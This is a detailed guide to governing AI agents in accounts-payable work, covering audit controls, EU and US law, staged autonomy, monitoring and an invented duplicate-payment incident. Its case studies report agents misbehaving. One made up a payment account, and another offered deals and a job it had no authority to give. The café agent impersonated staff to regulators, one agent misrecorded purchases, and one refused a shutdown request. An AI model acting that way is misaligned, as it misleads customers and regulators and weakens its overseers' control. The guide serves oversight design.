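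Software lists the differences between the two versions, and either version may be the wrong one. If the clerks get 2% of ordinary invoices wrong and the agent gets 0.5% wrong, there will be about 95 differences in 3,800 invoices, and the clerk will have made the mistake in 76 of them. A department that assumed the clerks were always right would put the agent's error rate at 2.5%, five times the true rate, and reject the agent. A third person should therefore settle each difference without knowing which version is the agent's. At ten minutes each, this takes about 16 hours and costs $950.

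Comparing the agent's results with the clerks' misses any invoice that both got wrong in the same way, which may happen when the order itself contains the mistake. Checking a few hundred of the matching results against the original documents gives some idea of how common this is. The clerks should also finish their own version before they see the agent's, or automation bias will make the two versions agree too often.

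Some faults can't appear in such a trial. The agent never sends a payment, so it never faces a payment that times out, and no supplier answers its drafts. To test those parts of the job, the department has to rely on the faults injected into the copy of the system.

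## What law and internal control require

An agent can pass its trial and still lack the records an auditor needs, or do work that software may not legally do alone. The rules depend on the task. Paying suppliers falls mainly under the rules on company accounts, while hiring, dismissing or lending to people also falls under employment, data-protection and AI law.

### What management and auditors must show

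The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers companies that file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. Section 404 requires management to assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. A control is any step that prevents or catches errors in the accounts, such as a three-way match or a manager's approval.

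Using an agent doesn't shift these duties to anyone else. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of the software company Aptitude, says that if AI produces a wrong number, "it's still my name on the financial statements, not the AI vendor's".

Auditors test controls under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. They first test whether the control's design can prevent or detect a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to investors, if people with the right authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. Then they test whether the control operates that way in practice. For example, a finance manager's approval has a design fault if the screen hides the supplier's bank account, and an operating fault if a clerk approves under her name while she is on holiday.

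The standard also ranks four ways of gathering evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control. Asking alone is never enough. An agent's own explanation of a posting should be given no more weight than a clerk's answer.

An automated control generally counts as lower risk than one that depends on a person, provided the company controls access to its software and changes to it. That makes sense for code that subtracts one number from another, but less for an agent, whose results can vary from run to run. Under the standard, which predates AI agents, complex judgement is also a reason to collect more evidence. A company can avoid much of this extra evidence-gathering by leaving the match, the approval limit and the final payment check to ordinary code, because those steps are then the controls and the agent only prepares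 the work.

A material weakness exists when there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In the invented department, 8,500 ordinary invoices, worth about $8.5 million, pass each month without individual review. Management would have to show an auditor that the checks in code, or a later reconciliation, would catch a material error. A clean record would not be enough by itself. If $500,000 is material for this company, a monthly comparison that flags only differences above $1 million could miss a material error. However, controls don't have to be perfect, so one missed invoice doesn't necessarily make a control ineffective.

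A new control also has to run long enough before the year ends for the auditor to test it. If the department replaces its agent's model in December, eleven months of test results come from a version it no longer uses. The department should make such changes early in the year where it can.

It is also hard to separate duties in a small team. Garner Health, a private company with nearly 750 employees, has four people in accounting, and its finance chief told CFO Upside that Claude generates much of the work, from bank reconciliations to the monthly close. When a small staff makes separation hard, the PCAOB accepts other controls, but the auditor has to judge whether they work.

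### When a company relies on its agent

Most US companies assess their controls against a framework from COSO, a committee of five accounting and audit associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to language models and agents, but is not binding. According to KPMG (2026), COSO's frameworks set authoritative expectations, and guidance like this helps companies apply them.

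The working definition of reliance is the most useful part for an accounts department. A company relies on AI when it uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. The first two rows below are COSO's examples of reliance and non-reliance. The last row applies the definition to a common combination of agent and code.

| How the company matches the monitor invoice | Does it rely on AI? | Main evidence |
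|---|---|---|
| The agent matches it, and the finance manager approves using only the agent's result | Yes | Tests of the agent, its exact version and settings, and how staff resolved exceptions |
| The agent suggests a match, and a clerk repeats it from the documents, for every invoice or a sample | No | The clerk's record of the repeated match |
| The agent copies out the invoice, and ordinary code matches it | For the copied figures, but not for the match | Tests of the code, and comparisons of the figures with the PDF |

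The company still relies on the agent if the person approving its work sees only the agent's summary. The company then has to keep the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and retain enough records to show how the control worked.

COSO also describes an agent that posts reconciliations by itself, but only when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and someone then samples the results. The weak point is the agent's confidence. A department should use it for this purpose only if tests on the department's own invoices show that it separates right matches from wrong ones.

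The person who can change the agent's settings should not approve its output. Otherwise, a clerk could raise the price tolerance from $1 to $500 and then approve the invoices that now pass. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, recommends the same separation in CFO Upside.

### The records behind one payment

An auditor who picks the $9,000 monitor payment a year later should be able to trace it from the supplier's e-mail to the bank. The agent might not repeat the same steps if someone runs it again, so the records have to be complete enough for a person to repeat the check without the agent.

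| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The original PDF, and the order and receipts as they stood that day | Whether quantities and amounts agreed |
| The agent's identity, model version, instructions and settings | Whether the company had tested and approved this version |
| Each tool call and its result, with the time | Whether the agent searched for a second receipt |
| The approval limit in force | Whether the right person approved |
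| The approver's name, her decision and the screen she saw | Whether she had enough information to decide |
| The bank's confirmation | Whether the payment matched the approved amount and account |
| Any exception and its resolution | Whether someone dealt with it before payment |

Newer audit rules make it more important to keep the original PDF of a supplier's invoice. Amendments published in the Federal Register set out how auditors must evaluate information that a company received from outside and gives them in electronic form, such as these invoices. The amendments apply to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies the 2026 audit is the first one affected. If the department keeps only the figures that the agent extracted, the auditor can't tell whether the agent misread the invoice.

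Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose a shorter minimum for the log, covering changes in the agent's status, its actions, its decisions and escalations, and every human intervention. They illustrate the idea with an e-mail agent but do not test it. A finance department shouldn't copy two choices in their sample log. A language model decides when approval is due, and the person who made the request is also the approver.

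### Which tasks count as high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act's strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. For office work, the classification depends mainly on whether the system helps decide something important about a person. Annex III lists the relevant uses.

| Back-office task | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Matching, posting or paying supplier invoices | No |
| Correcting an address in a customer or employee record | No |
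| Filtering job applications or evaluating candidates | Yes |
| Deciding on promotion or dismissal | Yes |
| Assigning work by personal traits or behaviour, or evaluating performance | Yes |
| Judging whether a consumer or sole trader is creditworthy | Yes |
| Judging whether a corporate customer is creditworthy | No |
| Detecting financial fraud | Not under the credit category |

An exception covers systems on the list that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. An agent that converts CVs to a standard format might qualify, but one that ranks applicants would not, because the exception never covers profiling, which means evaluating people from their personal data.

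An invoice agent can also become high-risk if a company starts using it to evaluate workers' performance, for example by scoring how many errors each clerk makes and using the scores in annual reviews. A company that turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use also takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for a system's developer. These are heavier than the duties of a deployer, a company that only uses the system. A company that builds its own hiring agent has both sets of duties.

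The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring, credit and the other uses in Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

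The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the postponement does not cover systems that interact directly with people. Providers of these systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A company that builds an agent to write to suppliers without a clerk's involvement should therefore have it identify itself as AI now.

### Oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, but a system whose only control is an "approve" button would be unlikely to meet the requirement.

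Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, look after the input data it controls and report serious problems, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also inform workers and their representatives. The company must tell applicants or borrowers that AI helped to decide their case. The people overseeing the system need "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A junior clerk who may question the agent's ranking but can't change it would not qualify.

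The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists several kinds of evidence for human oversight: the reviewer's name, what she may decide, what prompts her to intervene, where she can escalate a case, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. These are better evidence than an organisation chart, which doesn't prove that oversight takes place.

The company must also keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, according to the text on activeMind.legal. Six months is too short for a financial audit, because a log from January could be deleted in July, long before the auditor examines the year. Data-protection law also forbids keeping applicants' personal data longer than necessary, so an agent that works in both HR and finance needs separate retention periods.

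### When a human signature is not enough

Employers need to think about human review before December 2027, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Matching a company's invoice has no such effect on a person.

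There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a poor basis in employment, since applicants and employees can rarely refuse freely. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a manager's signature alone does not take a decision outside Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

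Suppose a company's HR agent ranks 600 applicants and a manager approves 570 rejections in an hour, spending about six seconds on each. The record contains 570 human approvals, but the company would struggle to show that she decided anything. Its case would be stronger if she had read the applications near the cut-off, checked a sample of the others, written down her reasons and moved some applicants up. Even then, applicants whose files nobody opened could argue that their rejections were fully automated.

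After a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, a human signature is even less likely to keep a decision from counting as automated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores automatically and sold them to lenders, who formally made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a recruitment service whose scores largely determine whom an employer interviews.

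### California's limit on dismissals

California passed a narrower law in 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law covers discipline and dismissal at public and private employers. It defines "automated decision system" broadly to include data analytics that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, if the result materially affects people.

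The employer's duties depend on how much weight the system has:

- An employer may never rely solely on the system to discipline or dismiss someone.
- If it relies primarily on the system, a person has to corroborate the result. If she can't, or if she finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
- In that second case, the employee must also receive a separate written notice together with the decision, and can request a description of the personal data that the system used.

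The law doesn't define "primarily", but if someone shows that a system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. HR should therefore record what else the manager considered in making the decision, and do so before any complaint arrives.

The standard for corroboration is fairly weak. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers before the law passed, says managers will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work samples and interviews. The law lists these only as examples and allows the reviewer to use the data behind the system's result. If a faulty door scanner recorded an employee as late 14 times, a manager could check the scanner's log and wrongly confirm the lateness, so a careful employer would look for evidence from another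 source.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation, but a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. An earlier version let workers sue, as the drafts on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The law doesn't cover hiring, though California's rules against discrimination by automated systems in employment have applied since October 2025.

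### Voluntary frameworks and financial supervisors

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that companies assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it, keep people meaningfully accountable, build in technical controls, and prepare users for their role. This means restricting the agent's tools and data, and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. The framework is voluntary, and a company that follows it can still be liable under ordinary law.

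In the United States, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Cheng and colleagues summarise its four functions as governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, and note that it does not specify how to control an agent while it runs. NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. The framework is voluntary for private companies, but a customer can make any of these documents binding by writing it into a contract.

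Financial supervisors have begun to address agents. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned in December 2025 about agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or leave steps that are hard to trace. Firms' existing duties to supervise and keep records apply to agents, and the warning created no new rules. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk that also cover agents.

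### Who bears the loss

Suppose the company lets its agent place orders, and the agent orders 500 monitors instead of 50. The supplier accepts, and the company owes $90,000 instead of $9,000.

In the United States, a company can't escape a contract merely because software made it. The federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, recognise contracts made by "electronic agents". Under the uniform act, such a contract can be valid even if no employee knew about or reviewed it. The act protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software and gets no chance to correct it, but this protection doesn't help a company whose own software made the mistake.

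The company may still have a defence under the general law of mistake if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the order was wrong. A supplier that had sold the company 50 monitors a year would have good reason to question an order for 5,000, but an order for 500 is a less clear case. An internal limit of $10,000 is no defence if the supplier didn't know about it, but enforcing that limit in the ordering tool would have stopped the order.

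In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on deals made by trading programs. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, the programs traded at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the deals. The court held that the exchange had no right to do so. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court examined what their programmer had known, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so a court might have to examine what someone else knew, such as the employee who supervised it.

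A company can also be held liable for false statements its software makes. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, which the airline's rules did not allow. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, and awarded him about C$812 including interest and fees. This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a careless statement, not a contract. But a company would have trouble arguing that it is not liable for what an agent writes to suppliers in its name.

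Payments to the wrong account are hard to reverse. If a transfer was made with a US company's own login and the security procedure it agreed with its bank, the bank can usually treat the transfer as valid, and the company has to recover the money from the recipient. The company can pass the loss to the agent's vendor only as far as their contract allows, so it should check the vendor's liability limit before letting the agent spend money.

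### Duties, evidence and responsible people

Sarbanes-Oxley specifies which executives must certify the accounts. The other roles in the last column are suggestions for a company like the fictional one.

| Duty | Source | Evidence needed | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify the accounts | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | Signed certificates and reports of known control faults | Chief executive and finance chief |
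| Show that payment controls work | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | Tests of design and operation; documents and approvals for sampled payments | Finance chief |
| Control changes to the agent | COSO guidance (voluntary) | Versions of the model, instructions and limits, with the approver of each change | The agent's owner, who may not approve its invoices |
| Oversee high-risk systems | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from 2 December 2027 | Overseers' training and powers; interventions; logs for at least six months | Head of HR or lending |
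| Inform workers and people affected by decisions | EU AI Act, Article 26, from 2 December 2027 | Dated copies of the notices | Head of HR or lending |
| Keep important decisions about people from being solely automated, unless an exception applies | GDPR, Article 22, in force | What the reviewer read, her reasons and any results she changed | A manager who can overrule the system |
| Corroborate discipline and dismissals | California SB 947, from 1 July 2027 | Supporting evidence, the reviewer's conclusion and the employee's notice | HR manager |
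| Assess risks and limit the agent's powers | Singapore and NIST frameworks (voluntary) | Risk assessment, list of permissions and approval points | The agent's owner |
| Honour valid orders placed by the agent | Electronic-transactions and contract law | Orders, messages, spending limits and supplier confirmations | Head of purchasing |

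## Letting an agent run unattended, watching it and taking authority back

An agent that passes its tests is ready to start work. The company can extend the agent's authority in stages and withdraw it if the results get worse.

### Five stages of authority

For the invented department's invoice agent, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to enter | Limits | What sends the agent back |
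|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | The agent works out an answer for each live invoice, but the clerks don't see it | A pass on the department's own test cases | It can read records but not change them | An attempt to use data or tools outside its job |
| 2. Propose | A clerk sees the agent's answer and makes the posting herself | A month alongside the clerks with no more errors than they make | Drafts only | More errors than the clerks make, two weeks in a row |
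| 3. Act after approval | Software posts and pays what the agent has prepared once a person approves | Few corrections by clerks, and reviewers who catch planted errors | One approval for each exact payment | A route around the approval gate, or more requests than reviewers can check |
| 4. Act within limits | Ordinary invoices go out without approval, and a clerk checks 20% of them the next day | An error rate below 0.83%, and a tested way to cancel payments | Known suppliers; caps on amounts | Three or more errors in the weekly sample, two weeks in a row, or one payment to a wrong account |
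| 5. Run unattended on a defined class | The same, with a 5% sample | Six months at stage 4 without a step back, and a rehearsed takeover by staff | Only invoices that match their order and receipt, with unchanged bank details | A payment outside the class, an unexplained difference in the records, or a new model |

Nobody approves individual payments in stages 4 and 5, so both count as unattended operation. Stage 5 covers a narrower class of cases and has fewer checks.

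Each type of case has its own stage, so the same agent might be at stage 5 for matched invoices, stage 3 for short deliveries and stage 1 for tax questions. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes this arrangement for each of an agent's skills. Every promotion needs evidence and a recorded human decision, while demotion is automatic when quality falls. *Soei* (2026) has a similar design for coding agents, in which the agent loses its level if a model upgrade makes the test results worse.

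Good results alone don't justify moving an agent to the next stage. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats an agent's ability as one factor in deciding how much autonomy to allow it. For example, separation of duties would rule out letting an agent update suppliers' bank details, even if it made no mistakes. *CAGE-1* (2026), another five-level scheme, advises most companies to begin with agents that only retrieve information or that need approval before they act.

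*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, promotes agents slowly and demotes them quickly. An agent drops a level immediately if it makes a critical error or if there are too few people to check its work, and any team member can trigger this demotion without formal approval. An ordinary rise in the error rate leads to demotion only if it lasts for two consecutive cycles. A calculation for the invented department shows why this delay is sensible.

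*HAIF* suggests that teams without past data start with a 20% sample, which covers about 405 ordinary invoices a week. If a good agent has an error rate of 0.5%, the sample contains about two errors, and reviewers who catch 60% of errors find about one. If a worse agent has an error rate of 2%, they find about five. A rule that demotes an agent when reviewers find at least three errors in a week would demote the good agent about one week in eight. Requiring two such weeks in a row would reduce this to about one pair of weeks in 65 and still catch the worse agent within two weeks about three times out of four.

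The sample costs $3,400 a month. If the checks happen while payments can still be cancelled, they also prevent about $2,000 in losses. These schemes are design proposals, so a department should borrow the order of the stages and work out its own numbers.

### How much authority companies give agents

Few agents in daily use seem to work alone for long. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with answers on this point, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One healthcare agent, for example, always looks up the insurance cover, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. The only team that let its agent explore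 freely did so in an isolated test environment.

The number of steps is a crude measure of an agent's authority, since one payment may do more harm than ten lookups. The data are from April to November 2025, and many respondents came from the researchers' networks. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed rates.

Coupa, which sells purchasing and payment software, claims in a press release (Coupa, 2026) that its accounts payable agent for payment batches "autonomously ran" 14 batches in its first five weeks, with 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. The average payment was about $8,400. Coupa also claims that one company saved $2,000 in staff costs in a week, for about $27 in AI credits. CFOtech interprets all these figures as one customer's results, but Coupa doesn't specify in the press release whether the payments came from one customer or several.

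"Autonomously" is misleading here, because the agent does not release the money. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a person or a separate system has to approve the release. So the agent is at stage 3, or at stage 4 if software gives the approval. Coupa gives no error rate, so a buyer can't tell from these figures whether the agent is ready for more authority. A buyer should ask how many payments people removed from the batches before release, and how many later turned out to be wrong.

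Users of coding agents extend authority much less formally. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from Anthropic's usage data that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Experience may justify some of that trust, but a run of luck could also produce it. A finance department should extend an agent's authority because its measured error rate is low enough, not because nothing has gone wrong recently.

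### A shop run by an agent

In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and let people talk it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

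Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), published in December, covers a longer phase with the newer models Sonnet 4 and 4.5. By then the business had expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures and better tools:

| Failure in the first phase | Repair in the second phase |
|---|---|
| Quoted low prices and short delivery times without research | Instructions to check prices and delivery before answering |
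| Sold goods below cost | A stock system that always shows what each item cost |
| Risked buying goods for customers who might not pay | Payment links, so that customers could pay before Claudius ordered |
| Had trouble keeping track of customers and orders | Customer-records software |

Claudius still couldn't pay for its own purchases. Anthropic had a person do that throughout, and Coupa similarly doesn't let its agent release payments.

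A second agent, introduced as Claudius's chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite the second agent, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that agents can also reinforce each other's errors, which is another reason not to treat two similar agents as independent checks on each other.

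The agents also tried to make deals they had no authority or legal right to make. Both were ready to sign a contract locking in a January price for onions until an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Pricing procedures didn't prevent either mistake because nobody had expected an office shop to trade onion futures or hire guards, but a list of permitted actions would have stopped both.

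All of this is Anthropic's account of its own models. The company changed the model, tools and instructions at about the same time, and its employees gradually tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. People still had to stock the shelves and rescue the agents from awkward situations.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. Its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, claims the vending business now runs about as well as people could run it, but concedes that simpler operations work better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). When about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to one of the company's agents, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event.

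A café in Stockholm has had similar trouble with its agent, Mona. In the café's first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, as Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, and the staff noticed. More seriously, it impersonated two employees in e-mails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Despite that headline, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café was struggling to make a profit, with $5,700 in sales since mid-April and less than $5,000 of its budget left.

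### What to watch

At stages 4 and 5, the department learns about most errors only after they happen. The first check is to reconcile the books against records that the agent can't write to. A bank statement reveals payments missing from the books, but not an invoice that the agent entered twice and the company paid twice, because the books and the bank then agree. A supplier's statement would show the extra payment, so the department should ask its largest suppliers for one every month.

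The second check is a random sample of the cases no one has reviewed. Ordinary code should choose the sample, and it should include cases where the agent was confident. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed send low-confidence answers to experts and also check a random share of the high-confidence ones.

The department has to allow for the errors its reviewers miss. Five errors found in a sample of 1,700 invoices suggest an error rate of 0.3%, but if reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the true rate is about 0.5%.

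The override rate is the share of the agent's answers that people change or reject. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents for running computer networks, in which a pattern of overrides triggers a review and possibly a demotion of the agent. If the rate rises for only one kind of exception, a rule is often missing. If it falls to nearly zero, the agent may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped reading its answers.

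Queue age shows whether people can keep up. The invented department reviews 71 exceptions a day. If a reviewer goes on leave and her colleagues manage only 50, the queue grows by 21 a day, and after ten working days 210 invoices are waiting. That is more than four days of work, enough to miss some early-payment discounts. The department should watch the age of the oldest case as well as the average, because a steady flow of easy approvals can keep the average low while everyone avoids a difficult invoice.

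### When the escalation rate falls

Suppose the agent escalated 300 exceptions in March and only 150 in June. It may have learned to handle more of them, perhaps because the department added entries to the exception catalogue. It may also have started to settle cases that still need a person, or to mistake exceptions for ordinary invoices. A third possibility is that fewer difficult cases arrived. The escalation rate looks the same in all three situations, so the department needs other evidence:

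| Check | The agent has improved | The agent misses exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Code counts exceptions from the orders and receipts | The agent's own count agrees | The agent's own count may be lower |
| A clerk checks 30 cases of a kind the agent used to escalate | One error or none | Many errors |
| The agent repeats old cases that needed a person's decision | It still escalates them | It settles some itself |
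| Staff track suppliers' complaints and later corrections | No change | A rise some weeks later |

If the code's count has also fallen, the mix of invoices has probably changed. The first check works only for exceptions that code can recognise, such as a difference in quantity. An agent can also count an exception correctly but decide it wrongly, so the clerk's sample is the most useful of the four checks.

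The 30-case sample takes five hours and costs $300. If the agent gets 2% of cases wrong, as a clerk does, the sample will usually contain at most one error. If it gets a third wrong, the sample will contain about ten. At that rate, the 150 cases the agent no longer escalates would produce 50 errors a month, costing $20,000, while saving only $1,500 of the clerks' time.

### Changes to the model, instructions or tools

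An agent's results can also drift when someone changes part of it. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that newer models broke workflows built around the old ones, so they kept the old model running alongside the new. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) recommends managing prompts, models, tools, memories and policies as versioned releases, as companies already do with other software. Staff can also use the version numbers logged for auditors to find all the invoices that a faulty version handled.

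For the invented department, a change could go through these steps:

1. The agent's owner records what will change, why, and who approved it. She changes one thing at a time where possible, so that she can tell what caused a difference.
2. The old and new versions both run on the department's test cases.
3. For a week, the new version works on live invoices at stage 1 while the old one continues to do the job. Code lists every difference between them.
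4. The new version takes over at stage 4, with a 20% sample, even if the old one had reached stage 5.
5. The old version stays ready for at least a month in case the department has to switch back.

A small change to the instructions should be treated like a new model, because one sentence can affect every invoice. The department also needs to know when its vendor changes something. It should ask for a fixed model version and advance notice of that version's retirement, since the department can't switch back to a model the vendor no longer offers.

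### Twelve bills paid twice

In this invented incident, the agent has sometimes dropped the leading zeros from invoice numbers, so on Monday morning someone adds an instruction to copy each number exactly as printed. The change passes the test cases and goes live without the week of comparison.

On Thursday at 9 a.m., a clerk opens the electricity company's statement and sees two payments of $640 for one bill. The company had sent a reminder with a copy of the bill before the first payment arrived. The agent entered the copy as invoice "4471 COPY". The duplicate check compares invoice numbers, so it treated the copy as a new bill.

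**Stopping the agent.** The clerk presses the stop button without asking anyone. The program that controls access then blocks the agent's next call and holds all queued payments. Someone saves the logs and lists the invoices the agent left half-finished. The stop button can't depend on the agent's cooperation. When a Fortune journalist told the agent in Lichtenberg's account to shut itself down and hand control to a person, it refused, though that was perhaps the right answer to a stranger.

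**Finding the affected cases.** The log lists 1,428 invoices that the agent has processed under the new instruction. Code compares them with all invoices from the past year, because the originals may be older than the change, and finds 31 possible duplicates with the same supplier and either the same amount or the same digits in the invoice number. Clerks spend about five hours comparing the documents and confirm 12 duplicates. The rest are regular charges such as rent.

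The department then runs the old version on all 1,428 invoices in its test system and lists every difference, to check whether the new instruction has caused other errors. At 19 cents an invoice, this costs about $270. The department also repeats the search for duplicates on the month before the change and finds none, which is evidence that the new instruction caused them.

**Reversing the payments.** The 12 duplicate payments add up to $8,400. Three of them, worth $2,100, are still in the queue, so a clerk cancels them and then reverses the postings. The other nine have gone out, so the clerks ask each supplier for a refund or agree to deduct the amount from the next bill, and they record what each supplier owes. One person keeps the list and closes a case only when the supplier's statement is correct.

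To repair the cause, the department has code remove words such as "copy" and "reminder" before it compares invoice numbers. Code also holds any invoice with the same supplier, date and amount as an earlier one. The department didn't go back to the old instruction because that would bring back the missing zeros.

The other controls missed the fault for different reasons. The bank statement agreed with the books. The three-way match stopped duplicate invoices for goods, because the first invoice had already used up the goods receipt, but electricity bills have no goods receipt. The daily sample included two of the duplicates, but the reviewer approved both because their numbers and amounts matched the PDFs. Reviewers now also search for earlier payments to the same supplier.

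The 12 copies become test cases, along with variants such as "second notice" and a scanned page with a stamp. Once the agent passes testing again, it returns to stage 4 for invoices that have an order, but only to stage 3 for those without one. If 1,200 invoices without an order arrive each month, collecting the 3,800 results needed for another promotion will take more than three months.

### Keeping people who can take over

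Stopping the agent is easy only if someone else can do the work. The invented department receives 476 invoices a day, and a clerk needs ten minutes for each. Processing them without the agent would take 79 hours a day, or about ten full-time clerks. If the department has kept only two, they can process 96 invoices a day, and a five-day stop would leave 1,900 waiting.

A fixed workflow can reduce the gap. If ordinary code can process 7,000 of the 10,000 monthly invoices without the agent, the remaining 3,000 need about 24 hours of work a day, or three clerks. The department could keep two experienced people and arrange in advance to borrow a third. The clerks should start with invoices that are about to fall due or lose a discount. Many of the others can wait a few days without harm.

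The clerks also need to be able to do the job. They have to know how to match an invoice by hand, how to find out from the log what the agent has already done, and whom to call at the bank. Someone technical must be able to restore an earlier version. At least one person with authority to approve payments has to be available every working day. To keep staff in practice, the department should switch the agent off for a day every quarter and count how many invoices they complete. The exercise also reveals expired passwords and instructions that only the agent has been using.

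Large companies sometimes have to take work back from an AI system permanently. According to *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026), Starbucks dropped an AI system for counting stock after nine months, following reports that it was inaccurate. A company about to cut staff because an agent is doing well should first work out how long it would take to hire and train replacements, because its fallback has to last that long.
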